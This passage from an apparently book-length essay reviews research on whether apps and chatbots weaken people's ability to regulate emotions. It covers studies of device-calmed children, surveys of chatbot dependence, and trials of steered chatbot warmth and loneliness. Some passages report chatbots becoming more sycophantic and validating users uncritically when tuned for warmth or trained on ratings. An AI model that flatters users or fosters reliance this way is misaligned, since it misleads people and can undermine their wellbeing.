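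With so few students, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers present them only as descriptive and don't claim to have shown that the chatbot works as a treatment. If the pattern holds, it suggests that people practise more with a chatbot built for practice than with one that will talk about anything. High adherence is hard to interpret on its own, because a student who opens the chatbot every day may be practising a skill or may have come to rely on the chatbot. If a programme gradually withdraws its support, use should eventually fall.

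### Three apps for the same evening

The woman comes home from the argument with her manager and opens one of three apps. The first plays calming music as soon as it detects that she is tense. The second asks what she wants to feel and why, then chooses the music. The third teaches her to reappraise and prompts her less each week. The table compares the three apps on the five conditions.

| Condition | Plays calming music | Asks what she wants to feel and why | Teaches reappraisal, then prompts less |
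|---|---|---|---|
| She notices and names the feeling | No, the app detects it | Yes, when it asks | With a prompt at first, later without one |
| She chooses or understands the strategy | No | She chooses the aim, but not the method | Yes, if the lesson is any good |
| She does part of the work | Hardly any | Some | More each week |
| She gets less help over time | No | No | Yes |
| She uses it elsewhere | Only if she works out for herself what helped | She might start asking herself the question | Only if she tries it without the phone |

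The first app may still be the right one for tonight. If she is exhausted and has to be up at six, forty minutes of slow piano could help her more than a lesson. This is substitution, which is fine on most evenings. Whether using it every evening harms her, for instance by letting her avoid the problem or get out of practice, is a separate question.

The second app differs only slightly from the first, but the change could make a real difference. If she types that she wants to feel calm because she needs to sleep, music is a sensible answer. If her reason is that she can't face her manager on Friday, she may notice that music won't fix that. The benefit comes from answering the question, so it doesn't depend on the app choosing the right song. It would probably disappear if the designers replaced the text box with buttons she could tap without thinking.

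The third app might start by showing her how someone else reappraised a row at work. The next week it could ask her for one other explanation of the manager's behaviour before offering its own. Later it might wait until the morning after a bad day and ask only what she had tried. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) describes a design study with 17 young adults. One of the four scenarios they could choose was to plan a similar chatbot that would help them "need it less over time".

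This app meets the conditions in theory, but it might not work. If it reduced its prompts on a fixed schedule, they could stop before she had learned reappraisal. If it waited until she was doing well, it would need data on how she was doing, and it would have less as she used it less. If she hasn't opened it for three weeks, she may have learned to see arguments differently, or she may have gone back to lying awake.

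## When outside help replaces or weakens the skill

Suppose the woman who argued with her manager chooses the app that plays calming music as soon as it detects tension, and uses it every evening for a year. The app may well improve her evenings. It replaces her own efforts to calm down, but it weakens the skill only if it leaves her less able to calm herself. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, but the closest evidence comes from young children whose parents calm them with phones and tablets.

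### Four routes to erosion

She might get out of practice, because the app lets her skip all four stages of regulation that she would otherwise have to go through herself. Mostafavi, in *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*, quotes Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, on the same loss in families. Radesky argues that the more often parents use devices to soothe a child, the less practice both parent and child get at other ways of soothing distress.

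Other skills do seem to fade this way. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) cites studies that link satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. But a driver can go a year without planning a route, whereas the woman will still get upset in meetings, in traffic and on the phone to her mother, and will have to deal with it herself. The more of her bad moments the app handles, the more practice she loses. That may be a small share if she only uses it for music at bedtime, but it could be a large one if the app is a chatbot she also consults at her desk.

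Relief can also reward avoidance. Suppose a user dreads Friday's meeting, and an AI system plays music that calms her. The relief makes her more likely to turn to the music next time. But she has escaped the dread before learning that it would have faded anyway, or that the meeting would be bearable, so the thought of it frightens her just as much the next evening. Clinical psychologists give a similar explanation for why avoidance keeps phobias going. In exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias, patients stay with the thing they fear long enough to learn that it is safer or more bearable than they expected.

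If an app distracts a user from an argument, what the argument means to her stays the same, so it may upset her again when she comes back to it. Reappraisal can change that meaning, which may be why it works well over the long term. A distraction that calms her enough to think about the argument afterwards isn't avoidance, though.

Asking a chatbot questions can be a form of avoidance. The woman pastes in her manager's last email and asks whether it sounds like a threat. The chatbot replies that it doesn't, and she relaxes. An hour later she remembers a remark she forgot to mention, and asks again. Each answer calms her for a while but makes her more likely to ask again, because none can make her certain. Psychologists call this reassurance-seeking. It is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety, and therapists often help people to ask less and put up with not knowing. A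 chatbot will keep answering the same question at any hour, whereas a sister would eventually lose patience.

Denton and colleagues worry that people who use AI for comfort may become less able to tolerate ambiguity or delays in getting reassurance. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a survey of young chatbot users by Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), reports signs of this reliance. One participant double-checked things with a chatbot for reassurance, and another felt slightly distressed when chatbots were unavailable. Neither account shows that the person used to tolerate uncertainty better.

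Confidence could fall even if ability doesn't. When the woman goes to bed calm, she can credit herself or the app. After a year of calm evenings with the app, she has often seen it work but has had few chances to see whether she can calm down without it. One young person in the survey by Milton and colleagues sometimes felt almost helpless tackling a new problem without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn without one. That person was talking about learning, but the same thing could happen with emotions. On the other hand, Denton and colleagues report that practising a difficult conversation with AI can make people more confident when they have the real one.

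Finally, she may pay less attention to her own feelings because the app labels them for her. If it labels her as tense every evening, she has less reason to ask herself how she feels. She might also accept a wrong label. If the app labels her fear as anger, she may write an angry email about a problem that called for a conversation. Some participants in Milton's survey already used chatbots to "discover" their emotional state or to sort through their emotions.

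This route has the least evidence, and there is a good argument against it. Radesky advises parents to say aloud what they think their child is feeling, because it helps the child connect words with feelings. If that can teach a three-year-old, a label from an app might teach an adult. It probably depends on whether the adult compares the label with what she feels or just accepts it. The stressed employees in the previous section who became more aware of their emotions had charted their moods themselves.

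The woman's skill could weaken because she lacks practice or because she loses confidence in her ability. A researcher who asked her to reappraise in a laboratory would detect the lack of practice but miss the loss of confidence.

### Children calmed with devices

Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024), in *Cure for tantrums?*, cite a study in which 65 percent of parents used mobile devices to keep a child calm in public. To find out whether children whose parents do this become worse at managing their own feelings, they surveyed 265 parents in Nova Scotia, Canada, in 2020 and again a year later. The children averaged about three and a half years old at the start.

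Parents reported how often they let their child use media to calm down. The researchers sorted the answers into two groups, with 38 percent of parents in the group that did so regularly. Parents also rated their child's anger, impulsivity and effortful control, which is the ability to hold back a first impulse and keep attention on a task.

A child who has a lot of tantrums gives parents more reason to reach for a tablet, so a simple correlation would not show which came first. Konok and colleagues used a cross-lagged model, which estimates both directions:

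anger in 2021 = a × anger in 2020 + b × device calming in 2020 + other factors

device calming in 2021 = c × device calming in 2020 + d × anger in 2020 + other factors

The other factors include screen time, family income and how stressful parents find parenting. The first equation already includes the child's earlier anger, so b measures what device calming adds to the prediction. In the second equation, d measures whether angrier children later get devices more often.

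Children whose parents regularly calmed them with devices scored 0.30 points higher for anger a year later, on a seven-point scale, than otherwise similar children whose parents rarely did. They also scored 0.18 points lower for effortful control. Each gap is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but not trivial. Device calming did not predict impulsivity. Angrier children were somewhat more likely to be given devices later, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.094), a caution missing from the paper's abstract.

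In a similar study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, a team led by Radesky surveyed 422 parents of three- to five-year-olds three times over six months, finishing just before the pandemic. The main emotional outcome was reactivity, such as rapid shifts between sadness and excitement. The statistical model fitted the whole sample poorly, so the researchers reported results separately by sex and by how energetic and impulsive the children were. Using devices to calm children at the three-month survey predicted reactivity at six months in boys and in the more energetic, impulsive children. It did not predict reactivity in girls, or in either of the other two groups over the first three months.

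The table shows the main results in both directions. A value of 0.20 means that a child one standard deviation above average on the first measure tended to score 0.20 standard deviations above average on the second at the next survey, after adjusting for earlier scores. The models differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Children | Outcome | From device calming to the outcome | From the outcome to device calming |
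|---|---|---|---|
| All, Konok and colleagues | Anger | 0.13 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| All, Konok and colleagues | Effortful control | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Boys, Radesky's study | Emotional reactivity | 0.20 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Energetic children, Radesky's study | Emotional reactivity | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The last row fits a loop that Radesky describes to Mostafavi. A tablet stops a tantrum quickly, and the relief makes both parent and child want to use it again. The child gets less practice at calming down, has more tantrums, and gets the tablet more often. However, something else, such as a difficult few months at home, could also produce these numbers by increasing both tantrums and tablet use.

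Coyne, Maximiano Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving media use in early childhood*, followed 467 families for longer. Parents who more often used media to calm their children at about 18 months reported more aggressive and disruptive behaviour years later (0.19 on the same kind of scale). Coyne and colleagues suggest that the children may have had fewer chances to practise regulating their emotions. But the link was slightly stronger (0.23) for parents who used media to keep a child busy while they got things done. A toddler who watches cartoons while her father cooks isn't missing practice at calming down, because she wasn't upset. A broader factor, such as heavy screen use in general or parents having too much to do, may explain both links.

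Other studies found no harm. In *Temporal Associations Between Parents’ Daily Reports of Media Motivations*, 401 parents of one-year-olds kept diaries for 21 days. On days when a baby was fussier than usual, parents used more media to calm or occupy the child. Media use did not predict a fussier baby the next day, and parents reported more comforting the day after they had used more media to regulate the child. These diaries are good evidence that fussing leads to screens, but they can't rule out a change that takes a year to appear. The review *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* includes a study by Gueron-Sela and colleagues that found no link between calming children with devices during lockdown and later behaviour problems.

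The studies also differ on which children are at risk. Radesky's team found the clearest links in boys and in children who were already intense. Konok and colleagues describe an earlier study in which calming children with devices predicted more negative emotion later only in those who had shown little of it at the start. The studies measured temperament differently, so these findings don't strictly contradict each other, but a parent couldn't get consistent advice from them.

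Much of the uncertainty comes from relying on parents' reports. In all of these studies of device calming and later behaviour, the same parent reported how often a child got a device and rated the child. A worn-out father may notice more tantrums and also recall handing over the tablet more often. Konok's team, Radesky's team and Coyne's team each used a single question about calming. Nobody watched the children try to calm down without help. Konok's anger scale includes items such as whether a child gets angry when told to go to bed, which mixes how easily the child gets angry with how well the child recovers.

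A few hundred families are also too few to measure such small effects precisely, and splitting them by sex and temperament makes the estimates even less precise. In Konok's sample, total screen time predicted anger about as strongly as using devices to calm children did, and the researchers say their design can't separate the two. Families who dropped out had used devices for calming more often than those who stayed. Parents may also influence both device use and children's emotion regulation. According to a conference abstract from the Society for Research in Child Development, parents' ways of handling their own emotions predicted both how much they used media to regulate their one- and two-year-olds and how well the children regulated their emotions six months later.

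Even if calming children with devices does harm them, adults may be different. A preschooler is still learning a skill that the woman already has, and people may need much less practice to keep a skill than to learn it. When the child's father hands her a tablet, she also misses the chance to hear from him that she is cross because her tower fell down. The woman was alone in her flat, so she lost no such help. And most of these parents gave their children something to watch, whereas a chatbot can talk to an adult about the feeling. The child studies are a reason to check whether adults lose some of the skill, but not a basis for predicting how much.

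### Adults who feel their abilities fading

Some young adults say they are losing abilities to AI. In the summer of 2025, Milton and colleagues collected written accounts from 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. Participants explained what AI dependence meant to them and whether it applied to them, and 74 said it did. Their accounts of dependence combined frequent use in every kind of situation, a wish to save time, and the delegation of learning, decisions or the handling of feelings.

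Several of these people thought their skills had suffered. A programmer noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy as they reviewed more code and wrote less. Others had stopped thinking before asking AI. When participants who called themselves dependent wrote about emotions, they mostly described a habit. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they were anxious. A bystander described lost emotional ability most directly, writing that someone they knew could not process emotions without AI. But seeing a friend turn to a chatbot whenever she is upset doesn't show whether she could manage without it.

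The participants may have judged their own skills correctly, but Milton and colleagues did not test those skills. People can also feel less able when their ability hasn't changed. Milton and colleagues cite research in which people viewed themselves more negatively after a chatbot outperformed them. A programmer who watches a chatbot write code in ten seconds that used to take them an afternoon might feel that their skills are fading, even if they could still write it themselves.

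The researchers also gave participants questions from existing scales of AI dependence. Those who called themselves dependent scored higher than the rest on many items, but on average they still disagreed with them. Both groups typically disagreed strongly with the statement "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots." Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, many of which draw on addiction research, miss much of what people mean by dependence, including delegation, fading ability and lost confidence.

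The participants may also have been using the word "dependent" loosely. A student who asks a chatbot about everything, several times a day, may call herself dependent and mean that she relies on it heavily. If the scales measure distress and attachment, she could answer honestly and still score low. She could also score low while losing a skill, because someone who never goes without a chatbot has no chance to feel distressed by its absence or to discover what she can no longer do.

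### Three predictions from 2026

Three papers from 2026 predict that AI could weaken emotion regulation. These predictions are hypotheses based mainly on research about other skills, so it is worth asking what evidence would count against each one.

Šucha compares AI with lead in drinking water, where small doses that seemed harmless added up. Someone who uses a recommender, a writing assistant and a chatbot gets a little help from each, but regulators assess each one separately. Šucha suggests that the combined help could lead to "emotional outsourcing", in which people rely on stimulation selected by algorithms and don't develop their own ability to regulate their emotions. People could also get used to amplified emotional content and find ordinary experiences less satisfying.

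Šucha labels this a speculative hypothesis and states what would weaken it. Heavy users might show no decline in emotion regulation over time, or differences that existed beforehand might fully explain any decline. But Šucha also allows for a threshold below which exposure has almost no effect, so a finding of no decline could be dismissed on the grounds that exposure hasn't yet reached it. To make the hypothesis properly testable, someone would have to name the threshold before collecting the data. The comparison with lead also makes the case look stronger than it is, because researchers have measured what lead does to children, while Šucha notes that large studies find only small associations between digital technology and adolescents' well-being.

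In *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) predict, more narrowly, that teenagers who confide in chatbots will learn to seek validation when they could be learning to reappraise. They imagine a teenager who tells a chatbot that everyone at school hates her. The chatbot could sympathise without questioning the belief, or it could ask what happened and whether there might be another explanation. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings by adults. Jiao and colleagues argue that adults will prefer the sympathetic reply, and that chatbots therefore learn to validate feelings.

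Their proposed remedy is to lower the reward for a reply when its emotional tone matches the user's too closely:

reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

They suggest setting λ to 0.1 and τ to 0.3. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would then lose 0.05 points (0.1 × 0.5), and one with a similarity below 0.3 would lose nothing. But this formula penalises matching a mood, which isn't the same as regulating someone's emotions for them. A chatbot that answered the teenager's despair with a cheerful quiz would avoid the penalty, even though it would be distracting her and teaching her nothing.

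Jiao and colleagues consider such validation harmless for adults, who have already learned to regulate their emotions. Yet they also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to argue that people become less competent at a task when a system takes it over. Bainbridge was writing about industrial operators, who are adults with established skills. If the argument applies to feelings, it should apply to the woman as well as to the teenager. The prediction about teenagers would look doubtful if those who used validating chatbots learned to reappraise without help as quickly as similar teenagers who didn't. The claim about adults would be wrong if heavy users among them got worse at regulating their emotions.

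Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, cover a wider range of harms. Companies tune their systems to what users like in the moment, and users can report that a reply soothed them but not how a hundred such replies will affect them. Denton and colleagues predict lower emotional resilience, partly because a chatbot that rarely shows anger, disappointment or needs of its own may leave people less tolerant of friends who do. They also report that AI companions have long-term benefits for people who already have a moderate number of social ties. So the prediction needs to specify who will be harmed, or supporters could count either result as a success. If isolated heavy users stayed as tolerant of arguments and slow replies as they were at the start, that would be evidence against it.

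### The case against alarm

Nobody regulates their emotions entirely alone. A widower wears his wife's old scarf, a nurse sings on the drive home, and many people rely on coffee to get through the morning. Philosophers call such use of objects, places and other people affective scaffolding. Unlike a tutor's support, which is withdrawn as the student learns, affective scaffolding can be permanent. On this view, judging the woman by what she could do without any help holds her to a standard that no one meets, and replacing one support with another isn't necessarily a loss.

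Hollenstein and Faulkner describe social baseline theory, which holds that people regulate their emotions more easily around others, especially those they feel close to. If that is right, regulating emotions alone is unusually hard, and how well a person does it alone isn't the natural measure of her ability. We don't think a man has lost any ability because he copes better when his husband is home.

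This is a good reply to anyone who treats substitution as harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that erosion never happens. Researchers would have to find out whether the woman can still calm herself after a year with the app. The philosophers address how much it would matter if she couldn't, which depends partly on whether the help will be there when she needs it. She can't put on headphones while her manager is talking. And while a scarf stays the same from year to year, a company can raise its prices, close the service or change what the app is designed to do.

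The strength of the objection depends on who is using the help. Someone in acute distress, such as a man having a panic attack at two in the morning, needs to get through the next half hour and is in no state to learn reappraisal. He loses very little practice by letting a voice slow his breathing. Jiao and colleagues accept that validation is standard in a crisis because it can prevent things from getting worse. But if he has an attack every week and always uses the app to end it, he may never find out that attacks pass by themselves. The app could then maintain his fear, even though using it was clearly right the first time.

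The case for substitution is strongest in advanced dementia, because an app that soothes a woman with music every afternoon takes little from her that she could have kept. Her carers should worry more about whether the music soothes her, and about who will play it if the service closes. The case is weaker for people with milder cognitive problems. Someone recently diagnosed may still be able to calm himself by ringing his brother or going for a walk, and may want to keep doing so for as long as he can.

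Teenagers are still learning to regulate their emotions, and they will need the skill for sixty years. Hollenstein and Faulkner point out that adolescents may not gain many new strategies as they grow up, but do get better at using the ones they have. Digital tools might help with that. Texting, for example, gives teenagers a moment to think before they reply, which could make it easier to reappraise the situation than in a face-to-face row. But the delay could also mean they get less practice at handling feelings on the spot. Researchers can't yet say which effect is larger, since they know little about how much teenagers use digital tools to regulate their emotions.

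How a person uses outside help probably matters more than how often. If she texts a friend after a fight with her father, she has to find words for what she feels and wait for an answer she may not like. If she asks a chatbot to write her apology to him, the apology may be better, but she gets less practice working out what she is sorry for.

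## How comfort from a chatbot turns into reliance

A playlist can only offer the woman songs that already exist. If she tells a chatbot about the argument with her manager, it writes a reply about that argument, and writes another if she says the first one missed the point. It will answer at three in the morning, when her sister is asleep, and it may still have a record of the conversation next week.

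*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support from AI often starts by accident, in the middle of some other task. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot for help with an email to her manager, mention that she is furious, and get a sympathetic answer. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship between colleagues, which also starts with shared work. They expect a good first experience to change whom she turns to next, because a chatbot is never busy or tired, as friends sometimes are.

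Few people would worry if someone changed her habits because a colleague turned out to be a good listener. Even the best colleague has bad days and goes on holiday, so she would still have a reason to keep up with her other friends. A chatbot is almost always available, which may weaken that reason. Researchers can test whether people start to prefer a chatbot to other people, and whether they miss it when it's gone.

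### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Almost half of the users with severe psychological distress had done so.

Other surveys with different questions give similar figures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33 percent of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Most used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5 percent used products designed for companionship. A law that covered only companion apps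 would therefore miss most of this use.

Emotional support still accounts for only about 3 percent of interactions on platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Shi and colleagues. That fits with the surveys if many people seek such support only occasionally.

Loneliness only partly explains why people turn to chatbots for comfort. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason, chosen by 62 percent, was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Only 40 percent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71 percent were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so many had someone to call and chose not to. About three quarters often or very often found the chatbot helpful or relieving.

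### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend people. They called this behaviour relationship-seeking, which includes joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences and showing an interest in the relationship.

The simplest way to produce it would be to instruct a chatbot to be friendly, but a participant could undo that by asking it to act more like a tool. The researchers instead changed the numbers inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

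steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, using a variant of the method that LUCID's researchers used for songs. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The number λ controls the direction and strength of this effect. The trials used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the model stayed coherent.

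Raising the dial from λ = −1.5 to λ = +1.5 increased the model's score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 37 percent to 89 percent. So people who liked a warmer model may have been responding partly to its friendliness and partly to being agreed with.

In the main trial, participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, 20 conversations in all. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The two trials had 3,534 participants in total.

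### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from a thing, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he expects to enjoy very little. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in people who talked to a chatbot every day.

They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, by asking each week whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The table compares warmer models (λ above 0) with colder ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

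| What participants reported | Warmer models minus colder models | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 points on average | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | Little change |
| The model understood them | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with warmer models |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with warmer models |
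| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Engagement with the warmer models fell slightly, by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month. Engagement with the colder models rose by 0.19 points per conversation, which accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two.

The rise in separation distress, about 2 points a week, is harder to interpret. It came mostly from the last week, when people were about to lose their daily access. In the first week, someone asked whether she was sad that the conversations were over knew that there would be more on Monday, but by the fourth week there were no more to come. Her answer could change for that reason even if she had been equally fond of the model all along. This doesn't explain why distress was higher with the warmer models, since everyone faced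 the same deadline.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting, λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that it was increasing. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, not far below the peak. They argue that companies that train models on ratings of single conversations overestimate how much people will keep enjoying warmth, because warmth is most appealing in a single conversation.

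### What people did when the chatbot was about to go

People may exaggerate or play down their sadness in a questionnaire, so the researchers also observed their behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave immediately or stay to say goodbye to the model without extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44 percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the rest (66 versus 36).

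The odds that someone would say goodbye to the chatbot were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Some of the goodbyes may be politeness, since people also say please and thank you to chatbots, but politeness alone doesn't easily explain the difference. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within each trial.

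Moderately warm models drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest model also drew a fair number, and overall there was no significant difference between warm and cold models. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16 percent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other models, perhaps because they had hoped for a kinder reply.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the model rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45 percent and both fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent liked the model more but wanted it less. The remaining 23 percent liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimated that one extra person would show this last pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer model rather than a colder one. The estimate rose to one extra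 person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

The second figure is a difference of about 9 percentage points, which would be a lot of people if it meant dependence. But the researchers sorted participants only by the direction of each trend, not its size. Somebody whose enjoyment fell by one point while her sadness rose by two would count, and the rise in sadness in the last week pushed everyone toward this pattern. The researchers also never asked participants to cut down, so they don't know whether anyone would have found it hard.

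### The effect of talking about feelings

The clearest sign of growing reliance was the difference between conversation topics. Reliance was measured by asking people whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. People assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher than people assigned to policy in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. Over the same month, their ratings of the model's helpfulness fell relative to the policy group's.

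The first gap isn't surprising, because someone who has spent the week discussing her marriage has more reason to continue the conversation than someone who has been debating rail fares. The growth of the gap is harder to explain this way, because the topics stayed the same. A person who confides in a chatbot every day may get into the habit of bringing it her problems, even as she finds it less useful.

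Memory had surprisingly little effect. People noticed whether a model remembered them and were slightly more inclined to see it as a friend if it did, but memory made no difference to their wellbeing or their enjoyment of the conversations. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much chatbots remember from one emotional conversation to the next, because they think memory speeds up attachment. This trial gives that proposal little support, but the chats were short and continued for only a month, so the models had much less to remember than they would after a year of long chats.

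Conversations with the warmer models slightly improved people's mood, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. Before and after the trial, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Warmer models made no detectable difference to either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects.

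People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation; the difference came from improvement in the policy group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed an opportunity to improve rather than being harmed directly. This interpretation again depends on comparing two trials that recruited separately, and it isn't obvious why discussing policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

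The trial tested a general-purpose model rather than one built for therapy. Its participants were members of the public paid to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, and most weren't looking for comfort. Someone who talks to one for three hours a night after a bereavement could respond very differently.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

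The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Some people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it also reported greater dependence and more problematic use.

The first result comes from random assignment, so it is evidence about cause and effect. The researchers detected no harm or benefit from a voice or from personal topics. The second is a correlation. Long conversations with ChatGPT might make people lonelier, lonely people might talk to it for longer, or something else, such as a bad month, might cause both. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

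*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the first version of the paper, reported some differences between the groups after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot each day. That adjustment can mislead. If an engaging voice gets people talking for longer, then comparing people who talked for ten minutes in each group means comparing unusually restrained voice users with unusually keen text users, and random assignment no longer guarantees that they are alike. The revised abstract doesn't mention those differences, and its conclusion is safer.

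At the start and end of the trial, participants also said whether they would rather discuss personal problems with a person or with an AI. Shi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, report that in the group assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. In the open-ended group, preference for humans fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. Preferences changed little among people who had discussed non-personal topics.

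This is good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do it again, since the researchers chose who would confide and who wouldn't. Shi and colleagues interpret the result as path dependence, but people might also have learned something true, such as that ChatGPT was better at this than they had expected. What people say they prefer may also differ from what they do. The researchers asked participants about time spent with real people and found no significant difference between the groups, so the weaker preference for human support had not visibly reduced that time by the end of the month.

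### Loneliness in both directions

A month may be too short for that. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed people for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries completed at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. At each survey, 26 to 30 percent had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

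People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. Those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated four months later. We would expect this pattern if loneliness drove people to chatbots and chatbots made them lonelier.

Chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation when Folk and Dunn measured it with a single question, but it did not predict feeling less connected on their broader scale of social connection. Feeling disconnected on that scale still predicted more chatbot use. Dunn's explanation is that the broader scale reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting wouldn't alter. The result for the single question could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

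Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for the reason in how people spend their time. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using it. People who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. So use for one purpose can spread to others, much as Shi and colleagues describe.

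The more involved people were with chatbots at the second survey, the less time they spent with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots displace human company. Multiplying the two links gives the size of this route:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average would be expected to have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a tiny difference. All three measurements come from the same survey, so they don't show which came first. For example, somebody who moves to a city where she knows nobody will see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more.

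Experiments on whether chatbots ease loneliness have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the Sasin business school's account of a talk by Julian De Freitas of Harvard, describes research in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as interacting with a person did. But *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of university students in which loneliness fell most among those assigned to interact with another student, and a supportive chatbot did no better than writing in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health.

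None of these experiments supports the idea that a few weeks with a chatbot makes people lonelier. Their results differ mainly on whether it helps. If long-term use does harm, the harm may build slowly or affect only people who choose to use chatbots heavily. Neither would show up in a short trial with assigned use.

Using a chatbot can also lead people to talk to each other. In another study that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. The woman could use a chatbot on Thursday night to work out how to start the conversation with her manager, and have it on Friday.

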